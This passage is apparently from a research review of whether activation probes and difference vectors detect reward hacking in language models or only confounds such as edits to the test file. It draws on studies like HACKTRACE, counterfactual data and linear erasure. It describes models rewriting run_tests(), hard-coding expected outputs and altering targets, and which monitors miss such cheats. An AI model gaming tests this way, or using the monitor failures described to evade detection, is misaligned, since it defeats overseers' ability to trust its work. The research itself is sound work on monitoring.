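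Some evidence suggests that the classifier detects more than the version. Wilhelm and colleagues trained further versions on mixtures containing 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent reward-hacking examples, which the classifier had never seen. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers and judged whether they gamed the evaluation. The F1 scores for these mixtures ranged from 0.760 to 0.946.

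F1 can be high even if a classifier can't tell one version's hacking answers from its honest ones. If a share p of a version's answers are hacks and the classifier flags every answer, precision is p and recall is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). When 82 percent of the answers are hacks, F1 is 0.90. The classifier's average score also rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, most steadily in Falcon and Llama. We would expect this if the classifier detected hacking, but also if it measured how much a model resembled the hacking version. Computing AUROC separately within each version's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

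### A vector from pairs without code

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) makes the best case for a general cheating vector. Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" vector from 60 pairs of sentences about non-programming subjects, such as support tickets and customer surveys. They then applied it to programming answers by Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, which had learned to cheat by rewriting `run_tests()`. The vector separated cheating answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. Vectors for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

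The sentence pairs contain no code, so the vector can't simply encode the words of the added function. The low scores of the other three vectors also distinguish this result from the forum experiment's first setup, where vampires and werewolves were enough. The average shortcut score didn't rise when the models trained without access to the tests, so training alone doesn't explain the result.

The pairs have confounds, though. In one, the shortcut sentence includes "so I can maximize my score by closing without fixing", and its partner includes "so I should fix the underlying problem properly". All three shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print contrast "I can" with "I should", and in each, only the shortcut sentence mentions scoring well. The vector might therefore respond partly to mentions of scores and evaluators.

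This explanation is possible for the programming answers because every cheat rewrites the test function, so a vector for text about evaluation could separate the cheats from ordinary solutions. Wu and Tang built a vector for awareness of being evaluated, and it followed the cheating much less closely. Its average score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed almost flat in Llama. This counts against the explanation, but awareness of being evaluated is not the same as writing about tests.

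Their training runs allow a more direct check. Early on, the models often rewrote `run_tests()` with real checks, which their own solutions failed. Later they replaced the checks with statements that only print a message. The later rewrites should score higher than the early ones on a vector that encodes cheating, but both should score about the same on a vector that encodes rewriting the function.

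### Comparing answers to the same problem

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of examples for *HACKTRACE*, consisting of 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve a programming problem. In each run the model had up to three turns to write code and could read the test results between turns. In one setting it could edit both its solution and the test file, and in the other the test file was read-only. GPT-5.4 judged most runs for shortcuts such as weakening the tests or printing the expected outputs. A human annotator, with help from a language model, checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97 percent of them.

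Models cheat more often on some problems than on others, so a detector can score well just by recognising the problem. Suppose the model cheats in nine of ten runs on a hard problem and in one of ten on an easy one. A detector that gives every run on the hard problem a score of 1 and every run on the easy one a score of 0 uses no information from the answers. Of the 100 comparisons between a cheating and an honest run, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.90.

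Jiang and colleagues therefore compare cheating runs only with honest runs on the same problem. They compute an AUROC for each problem and average the results over the 239 test problems that have both kinds of run. The detector in the example gives all runs on the same problem the same score, so its AUROC is now 0.5. Pairing likewise removes differences between problems from a difference vector when both sides of each pair solve the same exercise.

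Comparing runs within problems instead of across them can lower a score considerably. In the setting with editable tests, the CodeBERT baseline, a small language model trained to recognise successful cheats from the final files, scored 0.929 across problems but 0.737 within them. Three problems account for 80 percent of the successful cheats in that setting, so recognising those problems would have helped a great deal in the comparison across problems.

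Comparing runs on the same problem still leaves differences between the answers. When the tests were editable, the length of the final turn had an AUROC of 0.216, so cheating turns were usually shorter. When the tests were read-only, whether a run passed the visible tests had an AUROC of 0.742.

### When cheating nearly always means editing the tests

When the tests are editable, 98.2 percent of the cheating runs change the test file, so the labels "cheats" and "edited the tests" almost coincide, much as they do in the `run_tests()` pairs.

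Jiang and colleagues measured how well simple checks of the files would detect cheating. The activation monitor in the table is a linear classifier that scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. They trained it on labelled runs from both settings.

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| Type and extent of the test edits | 0.988 | 0.500 |
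| Test values copied into the solution | 0.614 | 0.978 |
| Test edits and copied values together | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activation monitor | 0.981 | 0.997 |

A single yes-or-no fact about the test file gives 0.920. We can also work out roughly how many honest runs changed the file. If a yes-or-no check flags a share r of the cheating runs and a share f of the honest ones, its AUROC is

½ · (1 + r − f)

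With r = 0.982 and an AUROC of 0.920, f is about 0.14, an approximation because the AUROC is an average over problems. The remaining aliasing is imperfect because about one honest run in seven also edits the tests, perhaps to change the formatting or add a case. Features that describe the edit can be used to separate many of these harmless changes from deleted or weakened tests, which explains the rise to 0.988.

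The activation monitor scores slightly below the file features when tests are editable, so its 0.981 is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the edit. The same problem appears with Llama 3.1 8B, which tampered with the tests in 2,506 of its 2,529 cheating runs. For that model, checking whether the file changed scored 0.942, and the best activation-only monitor scored 0.939.

A much smaller experiment had the same difficulty. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a faulty arithmetic grader also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt gave as a hint. Qwen 2.5 0.5B soon stopped calculating and copied the hint. A probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. When the author changed the grader to require written steps, hoping the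 model would disguise its cheating better, it went back to calculating.

### Attempted and successful cheats

A researcher also has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as cheating, such as when a model deletes one test but still fails another. Jiang and colleagues compared a label that marks every attempted shortcut with one that marks only shortcuts that pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set.

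When the tests were editable, monitors trained on successful cheats detected other successful cheats well, but their AUROC for attempts was between 0.133 and 0.650. Most of these monitors ranked attempts below honest runs. Monitors of the same types trained on attempts scored between 0.946 and 0.998.

The training labels explain much of this. When tests were editable, only 294 of 11,003 attempts to cheat succeeded, so the success label put about 97 percent of the attempts in the same class as the honest runs. The read-only setting, where test files could not be edited, supplied 97.6 percent of the successful cheats. For a monitor trained on these labels, an edited test file was therefore evidence that a run did not belong to the positive class.

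Jiang and colleagues then trained only on runs with editable tests, to see whether mixing settings had caused the reversal. A monitor trained on the 294 successes had an AUROC of 0.435 for attempts, while one trained on 294 attempts from the same problems had 0.941. They also tested a self-report probe, which reads activations after someone asks the model whether it responded truthfully and fills in "Yes" as its answer. Its AUROC was 0.177 when trained on successes and 0.990 when trained on attempts. The reversal therefore did not depend on the read-only runs.

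The success-trained monitors worked reasonably well on runs that passed the visible tests, with scores of 0.851 for the activation monitor and 0.930 for the self-report probe. On runs that failed, the scores fell to 0.471 and 0.158. Since a successful cheat has to pass those tests, the monitors may have learned signs of passing along with signs of cheating.

Probes trained only to predict passing also ranked attempts below honest runs, at 0.354 and 0.128. Ranking runs by whether they actually passed gives 0.427 for attempts, a much weaker reversal. The probes probably give attempted cheats especially low scores because a damaged test file is a good sign that a run will fail.

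### Cheats that leave the tests alone

Whether cheating coincides with editing tests depends on the model and how it was trained. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the solution file and the test file. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on examples, 1.2 percent of which cheated, and then by reinforcement learning. When it always chose its most likely next word, every one of its cheats edited the test file. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wasn't trained on the examples never edited the test file when it cheated, but changed the target number in the solution file instead. A vector built from one model's cheats could therefore have a different confound from a vector built from the other's, even though both would be called "cheating" vectors.

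The read-only runs in *HACKTRACE* allow a similar comparison within one model. The test file cannot change in these runs, so checking for edits gives every run the same score and an AUROC of 0.5. Cheating solutions instead recognise the example inputs or print the expected outputs. Jiang and colleagues trained five versions of their activation monitor, which differ in how they combine information from the tokens. They used only runs with editable tests for training, where nearly all cheats are test edits, and then applied the monitors to the read-only runs.

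| How the monitor combines tokens | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Read-only tests, after training on both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.995 |
| Learned weights | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 tokens | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Eight highest token scores | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.997 |

All five monitors score very well on new problems with editable tests, but those scores don't predict how well they detect cheats that leave the tests alone. The monitor with the highest score, 0.990, falls to 0.671 on those cheats, making it one of the worst at detecting them.

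The monitor that averages the eight highest token scores is an important exception. It scored 0.959, so training almost entirely on test edits can produce a detector that also catches other cheats. But part of that score may come from words that both kinds of cheat share. Jiang and colleagues report that 93 percent of the read-only cheats contain a comment naming the shortcut, and a monitor that relies on a few high-scoring tokens could pick out such comments.

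The monitor with learned weights, trained on both settings, still had an AUROC of 0.980 on 2,132 solutions, from later training runs, that contained none of a list of telltale words, such as "hardcode" and "expected". It therefore didn't depend on those words, although the solutions could still contain expected outputs copied from the tests.

Many of the runs labelled as cheating did something the prompt allowed, because the main read-only prompt told the model that recognising the examples and printing their outputs would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, the model took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs. Their monitors, without further training, separated these from the other runs with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00, so the scores are not just a response to the permission. But a monitor that detects shortcuts equally well with and without permission may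 be tracking how the code works rather than whether the model is breaking a rule.

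## What training on minimally edited text teaches a model

Since 2019, researchers in text classification have studied a larger version of the same problem using counterfactually augmented data. People edit a text just enough to reverse its label, and researchers include both the original and the edited copy in the training set. As with contrast pairs, they hope that whatever the two texts share can no longer predict the label. But here they use the pairs to train a whole classifier, which they can then test on ordinary text and on other kinds of edits.

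### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,440 film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed only about a quarter, so many different small edits can usually reverse a review's sentiment.

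The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses word frequencies and of BERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
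| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned, for example, that "horror" predicts a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so "horror" tends to appear in positive reviews after revision. Training on both versions balances the two associations, so "horror" loses its weight, just as pairing balances the exercises in the `run_tests()` example.

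The edits left traces that let BERT tell revised reviews from originals 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the workers made positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so whether a review had been edited didn't predict its sentiment. The `run_tests()` pairs don't have this balance, because only the cheating answers contain an edit.

The benefit extended to other kinds of text. BERT trained on both original and edited reviews scored higher than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews: 85.1 percent versus 80.0 on Amazon reviews, 82.9 versus 79.3 on tweets, and 89.4 versus 85.3 on Yelp reviews.

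A follow-up supports the idea that people edit the right parts. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced passages in the training reviews with random words. Replacing the passages people had marked as expressing the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews by about 29 percent. Replacing everything else raised it by 1.5 percent, but lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 10 percent.

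### A harder task

The results are less favourable for natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise either sentence, which turned about 1,700 pairs into 8,300. BERT trained on the original pairs scored 72.2 percent on other original pairs but only 39.7 percent on pairs whose first sentence had been revised. Training on all 8,300 pairs raised accuracy on those revised pairs to 64.6 percent, compared with 44.6 percent after training on 8,300 original pairs.

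That improvement was measured on the same kind of edit the classifier was trained on. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on sentences from other sources. RoBERTa did better than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

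RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited data than after training on either set of ordinary pairs. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. They also found 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the edited data, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. A minimal edit mostly repeats the text it started from, so each new example adds less variety.

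### Contrast sets

Huang and colleagues still thought edited texts were useful for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts build such tests, called contrast sets, for ten existing datasets. Each set consists of small variations on one test example that usually change the correct answer. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every variation right.

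Consistency is a much stricter measure than accuracy. A binary classifier that ignores the edit gives both texts in a pair the same answer. Only one of those answers is right, so its accuracy is 50 percent, but its consistency is zero.

| Task | Score on original test | Score on contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
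| Reading questions with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task concerns sentences like "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends in "with great urgency" instead, "with" belongs to "demanded". A consistency of 17.3 means the parser hardly ever changed its choice when the ending changed. The edited examples were little harder for people, who scored 94.3 on the original film reviews and 93.9 on the edited ones.

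Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model has missed a distinction but not that it has learned one, because no set covers every possible variation. They also kept the sets out of training, since a model could learn whatever simple pattern the edits share.

### Why unedited features drop out

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Editing breaks the link between "horror" and a negative label, but it also breaks the link between the label and any genuine sign of sentiment that the editors leave unchanged.

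Suppose, for example, that the adjective in a film review and what the reviewer did are both valid signs of the review's sentiment. Each feature is +1 if favourable and −1 if not. The editors change only the adjective.

| Review | Adjective | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film. I saw it twice." (original) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "A dreadful film. I saw it twice." (edited) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
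| "A dreadful film. I walked out." (original) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "A wonderful film. I walked out." (edited) | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear classifier predicts the label as w₁ · adjective + w₂ · action. On the two original reviews, the features always agree, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the smallest such weights are ½ and ½. On all four reviews, least squares gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, because the action now appears equally often with each label. A new review that says only "I saw it twice" has an adjective value of 0 and an action value of 1. The classifier trained on the originals scores it ½ and labels it positive, while the one trained on the pairs scores it 0, which favors neither label.

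Joshi and He prove a more general version in which the features vary randomly around averages that depend on the label. Ideal edits move every valid feature to the average for the opposite label and leave the spurious features unchanged. Least squares then gives the spurious features zero weight, as intended. If the edits change only some valid features, the unedited valid features also get zero weight, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from spurious ones.

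Partial edits therefore have a cost and a benefit, and the balance depends on how much of the valid signal they cover. In the proof, all features have the same variance, and the valid features together are as informative as the spurious ones. Let *a* be the share of the valid signal (measured by squared length) that the edits change. The error is the average squared gap from an ideal classifier's scores, on test data where the spurious features have no connection with the label. Without edits, it is 1/6. Joshi and He conclude that partial edits do worse than this when *a* is below 0.767, but their derivation omits a correlation between the edited and unedited features, which both depend on the label. With that term included, the error is

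(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

and the threshold is 0.5. Edits that cover a quarter of the valid signal give an error of 0.30, and edits that cover three quarters give 0.07. The correction makes partial edits look better than the paper suggests, but edits that cover less than half of the signal are still worse than none.

Spurious features can also gain weight if the edits introduce them. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn a sentence that follows from another into one that contradicts it, and Joshi and He found that sentences with negation words were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. Classifiers trained on the edited data learned to treat negation as evidence of contradiction. On sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions, their accuracy was 55.7 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for classifiers trained on ordinary data.

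### Results by kind of edit

To test the theory on real text, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy on pairs made by each type of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantities changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
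|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements or insertions gave the best result on the same type of edit but mostly worse results than the baseline on other types. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, perhaps because that category includes many different changes.

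Some of these losses are uncertain. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment on five different samples of the data, training on word replacements beat training on ordinary examples on all six types. The losses from insertions held up better. On negation, for example, a model trained on insertions averaged about 58 percent, compared with about 67 percent for one trained on ordinary examples.

The type of edit also mattered less when most of the training data was ordinary. When only a tenth of 7,000 training examples were edits, models trained on different types of edit scored within a few points of each other on most tests. In a separate experiment on yes-or-no reading questions, where edits made up about 7 percent of the data, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit, including a rise from 61.0 to 70.8 percent on changed quantities. Training on one type of edit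 can therefore help with others, at least when ordinary examples still connect the unedited features with the label.

The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from Joshi and He, who started with 1,400 examples containing only insertions and added the other types of edit one by one, keeping the total fixed. Accuracy on sentences from other sources rose as the number of types grew. Collecting more of the existing edited data helped less. It beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, which suggests that later edits mostly repeated earlier kinds.

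### What carries over to difference vectors

In the worked example, the positive reviews average (1, 0) and the negative ones (−1, 0), so the difference vector is (2, 0). It has no component along the reviewer's action, even though the action is a valid sign of sentiment. Adding pairs with new adjectives would not change this, because averaging over wordings can't add an aspect of the concept that none of the edits alter.

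The condition applies to activations, though, not to the text. Suppose a model encodes tampering with a grader and hard-coding a result along separate directions. The `run_tests()` pairs would then give a vector with no component along the hard-coding direction, as long as the added line doesn't change activations along that direction. But if the model also has a general direction for cheating, which both tricks activate, the added line can shift the model's representation of the whole answer along that general direction, even though the rest of the code is unchanged, and the vector will include it. This may be why some of the *HACKTRACE* monitors trained almost entirely on test edits could also detect hard-coded results.

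A trained classifier also handles correlated features differently from the mean difference. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, derive a result like Joshi and He's for the spread-corrected classifier Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and call the loss of unedited features "myopia". Their derivation assumes that the features are uncorrelated within each class, so the classifier and the mean difference both give zero weight to the unedited features. If the adjective and the action were positively correlated within each class, the classifier would tilt away from the action, as the truth probe tilted away from formality, and a favourable action would count as evidence against a positive review. The mean difference would still have a component of exactly zero along the action.

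Training a model like BERT on edited text also changes the model, which may stop extracting features that the new labels make useless. Computing a difference vector leaves the model unchanged, so any information the vector misses is still in the activations, and better pairs could recover it. We therefore can't use a retrained classifier's poor results to judge how much information a frozen model's activations contain.

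The training data in these studies is also far more varied than a typical set of contrast pairs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's final datasets contain edits by 518 workers, who swapped adjectives, added sarcasm, changed star ratings and inserted qualifying phrases. If limited variety is a problem there, it should be a bigger one when every pair has the same added line.

Even models trained on these edits rely more on words than on sentence structure. Fan and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film predictable but praises its style and depth. A classifier trained on original reviews labelled it positive with 99 percent confidence, while one trained on edited reviews labelled it negative. They found more such errors in sentences with contrasts, negations and hypotheticals.

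### Looser edits and machine-written ones

One response is to allow larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model write reviews that resembled the originals but had the opposite sentiment, without requiring minimal changes. Training on these reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human edits. But larger edits also give the two texts more ways to differ besides the label.

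In tests by Fan and colleagues, human edits raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on three outside sets of reviews and comments from 90.3 to 91.6 percent, but two sets of early automatic edits lowered it to 81.6 and 83.8 percent. Language models now write more fluent edits, and researchers can check them more carefully. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs its editing model to change only the target feature and to leave even awkward phrasing alone. A second model judges each rewrite, and the procedure discards any that still fail after one correction. This keeps unwanted changes out of individual pairs, but a large set of edits could all pass even if they all change the target feature in the same way.

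Without such checks, repetition is common. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three language models edited texts in six languages. The models often just added "not", which frequently failed to change the label, and they changed similar words in English, German and Spanish. Translating a set of pairs into related languages may therefore add less variety than the number of languages suggests. Training a smaller classifier on the edits gave inconsistent results. On natural language inference in all six languages, English accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points, but Swahili accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.8. This was partly because many edits left the true label unchanged, so the training data contained wrong labels.

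Asking for very small edits can make this worse. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. They almost always succeeded when they could edit freely, but mostly failed when asked for the smallest possible edit. *iFlip* (2026) likewise found that methods that reversed more labels needed more edits. A researcher who asks a model for minimal contrast pairs may therefore get some in which the intended concept doesn't differ.

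*SALAD* (2025), by contrast, argues that simple prompts produce enough variation in context and sentence patterns. However, its prompts direct the model to the parts of speech that most affect the label, so the edits probably vary more in wording than in kind. Even varied edits depend on the texts they start from. In a study of medical images, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found that when only 1 percent of the data had labels, edited images were less diverse and less useful for training than newly generated ones.

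Higher scores on edited pairs don't show whether machine-written edits vary enough. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained a classifier to judge opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Adding checked machine edits raised its score on edited test pairs from 62.8 to 74.6 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary text only from 87.2 to 88.4. Unchecked edits raised the score on pairs to 68.7, so the checking helped. Testing whether the classifier learned more than the editing model's habits would require pairs with kinds of edits that the training data left out, as in Joshi and He's experiment. Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used such data to fine-tune large language models.

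## What erasing a direction can show about its meaning

Researchers can also erase a direction from a frozen model's activations and see what stops working. With the `run_tests()` pairs, erasing the difference vector also hides the added line. So if a probe then no longer finds cheating, or the model no longer cheats, that doesn't show that the vector stood for cheating.

### How linear erasure works

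The simplest method removes an activation's component along one direction. If v is the difference vector, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) · v

The two group means differ by exactly v, so this step makes them equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls it mean projection.

In the earlier example about truth and formality, true statements had activations (1 + z, z), false ones had (−1 + z, z), and the difference vector was (2, 0). Projecting out this vector sets the first entry to zero, so the activations for both kinds of statement become (0, z) and no longer depend on truth.

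Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which instead trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats with a new probe. One round is often not enough. In the example, the classifier's direction is about (1, −1). Projecting it out leaves every activation on the line through (1, 1), with true statements at ½ + z and false ones at −½ + z, so the groups still differ. A second round removes that line too, erasing all remaining information, including formality.

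Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of the iterative method for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of other words less, although the iterative method scored better on one test of bias.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change to the activations, on average, that hides a label from every linear classifier:

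r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, and W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the direction that varies with the label after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. LEACE therefore always subtracts a multiple of the difference vector, and the spread-corrected classifier Σ⁻¹v only determines how much. If half the statements in the example are true, LEACE subtracts (1, 0) from the true ones and (−1, 0) from the false ones. Both become (z, z), which keeps formality in both entries.

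Suppressing a behaviour by removing a steering vector's component from the activations is similar to this method. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two are identical if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction.

### Why success fits both readings

Belrose and colleagues prove that two groups are impossible to tell apart with a linear classifier exactly when their means are equal. "Impossible" here means that no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess. A post by EleutherAI, the research group where some of them work, adds a theorem about activations before erasure. Suppose a classifier gives each text the score β · h + α and has a lower average loss than any constant guess. Then

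β · v > 0

so every useful linear classifier points at least partly along the difference vector.

The proof is by contradiction. If β · v is zero or negative, the positive texts have an average score no higher than the negative ones. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing each score with its group's average cannot increase the loss. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because positive scores can only go up and negative scores can only go down. Every text now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier does better.

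The theorem applies to any classifier that predicts the pair label, whatever information it uses. In the worked example, a classifier that uses only the concept and one that uses only the words both have a positive dot product with v. Erasing v makes the group means equal, so neither classifier can separate the pairs afterwards. We'd therefore expect a probe to drop to chance whether v encodes cheating or the added line.

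The same theorem also supports using the difference vector v for steering. EleutherAI's post considers a model that relies on a concept somewhat different from the one the researchers labelled. If a classifier for the model's concept also predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess, adding v raises the classifier's score. The direction of v is the only one that guarantees this for all such classifiers. Because the guarantee covers many possible concepts, successful steering with v doesn't show which one the model uses.

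In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a fully trained linear probe must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the activations used to fit LEACE. A probe at chance may therefore not be an empirical finding, and only new data can test whether the erasure carries over. They also found that nonlinear classifiers could recover most of what LEACE had hidden. On new photographs of celebrities, linear classifiers identified erased attributes with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 across four image models, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might still use information that a linear probe can't find.

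Erasing v would affect the concept and the words differently in texts where they occur separately. If a cheating answer uses entirely different words, only the concept part shifts its activation, and the projection leaves 95 percent of that part's length. The projection leaves only 35 percent of the token part's length in an honest answer that contains the original words. Cheating in different words would therefore remain almost as easy to detect as before, but no measurement on the original pairs could show this.

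### Erasing the edit instead

A more informative test is to erase the confound and see whether the concept still separates. This requires null edits, which have the same size and place as the real edit but leave the intended concept unchanged. For the `run_tests()` pairs, a researcher could write exercises whose prompts say that the grader calls `check_answer()`. Adding `def run_tests(): pass` to an answer then has no effect on the grade. If the model treats the line as harmless, the difference between answers with and without it is

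w = t + p

The researcher erases w from the activations of the original pairs and checks whether a new probe can still separate cheating from honest answers. In the worked example v = c + w, with c perpendicular to w, so the groups still differ by c. If the model doesn't represent cheating at all, v equals w and the difference disappears. (Researchers can also remove w from v before using the vector, but here the aim is only to find out what v contains.)

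Some separation can remain after the erasure because the estimate of w is imprecise. In the example, w has length 3.04, so erasing a direction that is 10 degrees off leaves a component of length 3.04 · sin 10° ≈ 0.53, more than half the length of the concept part. The researcher should therefore check that the erasure also makes new null edits inseparable. Even then, the result rules out only the confounds that the null edits contain.

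A negative result is harder to interpret because erasing w can also remove part of c, which the test is meant to detect. If c and w have a cosine of 0.6, erasing w leaves 80 percent of c's length, and if they are parallel, it leaves nothing. The model might also represent the harmless line as a failed attempt to cheat, in which case w contains part of c.

Null edits are necessary because the original pairs cannot supply w. To see why, suppose a researcher estimates the edit's direction from a mixed set of answers. Let β be the share of edited answers that cheat minus the share of unedited answers that cheat. Leaving position aside, the average difference between edited and unedited answers is

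t + β · c

After the researcher erases this direction, every linear score must give it zero points. A score that adds one point for cheating must therefore subtract β points for the edit. The table gives the resulting scores relative to an honest answer without the edit.

| β | Cheating, with the edit | Honest, with the edit | Cheating, without the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
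| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no such answers | no such answers |

The last row shows perfect aliasing, where cheating answers with the edit get the same score as honest answers without it, whether or not the model represents cheating. Null edits avoid this problem because they compare honest answers with other honest answers, so β is zero.

### Does the model use what was erased?

After erasing a direction, researchers can let the model continue from the altered activations and measure its behaviour, instead of training a probe. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Amnesic Probing* because a probe can find information that the model never uses. They reasoned that if the model relies on a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at that task.

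"Amnesic Probing" used iterative projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT's activations just before it predicts words. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy before the removal was about 94 percent. As a control, the paper also tested removing an equal number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
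|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (a word's role, such as subject) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are convincing, since removing random directions did much less damage. The evidence for dependency labels is weaker, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and the random control was nearly as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy to 4.7 percent.

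A probe can detect information that a model doesn't need for predicting words. A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Similarly, a high AUROC for detecting cheating wouldn't show that a model's representation of cheating affects what it writes.

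Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They gave the model the correct label as an extra input and fine-tuned its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 74 percent for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had also removed other information. This check wouldn't help with the `run_tests()` pairs, because the label "cheats" would also tell the model which examples contain the added line.

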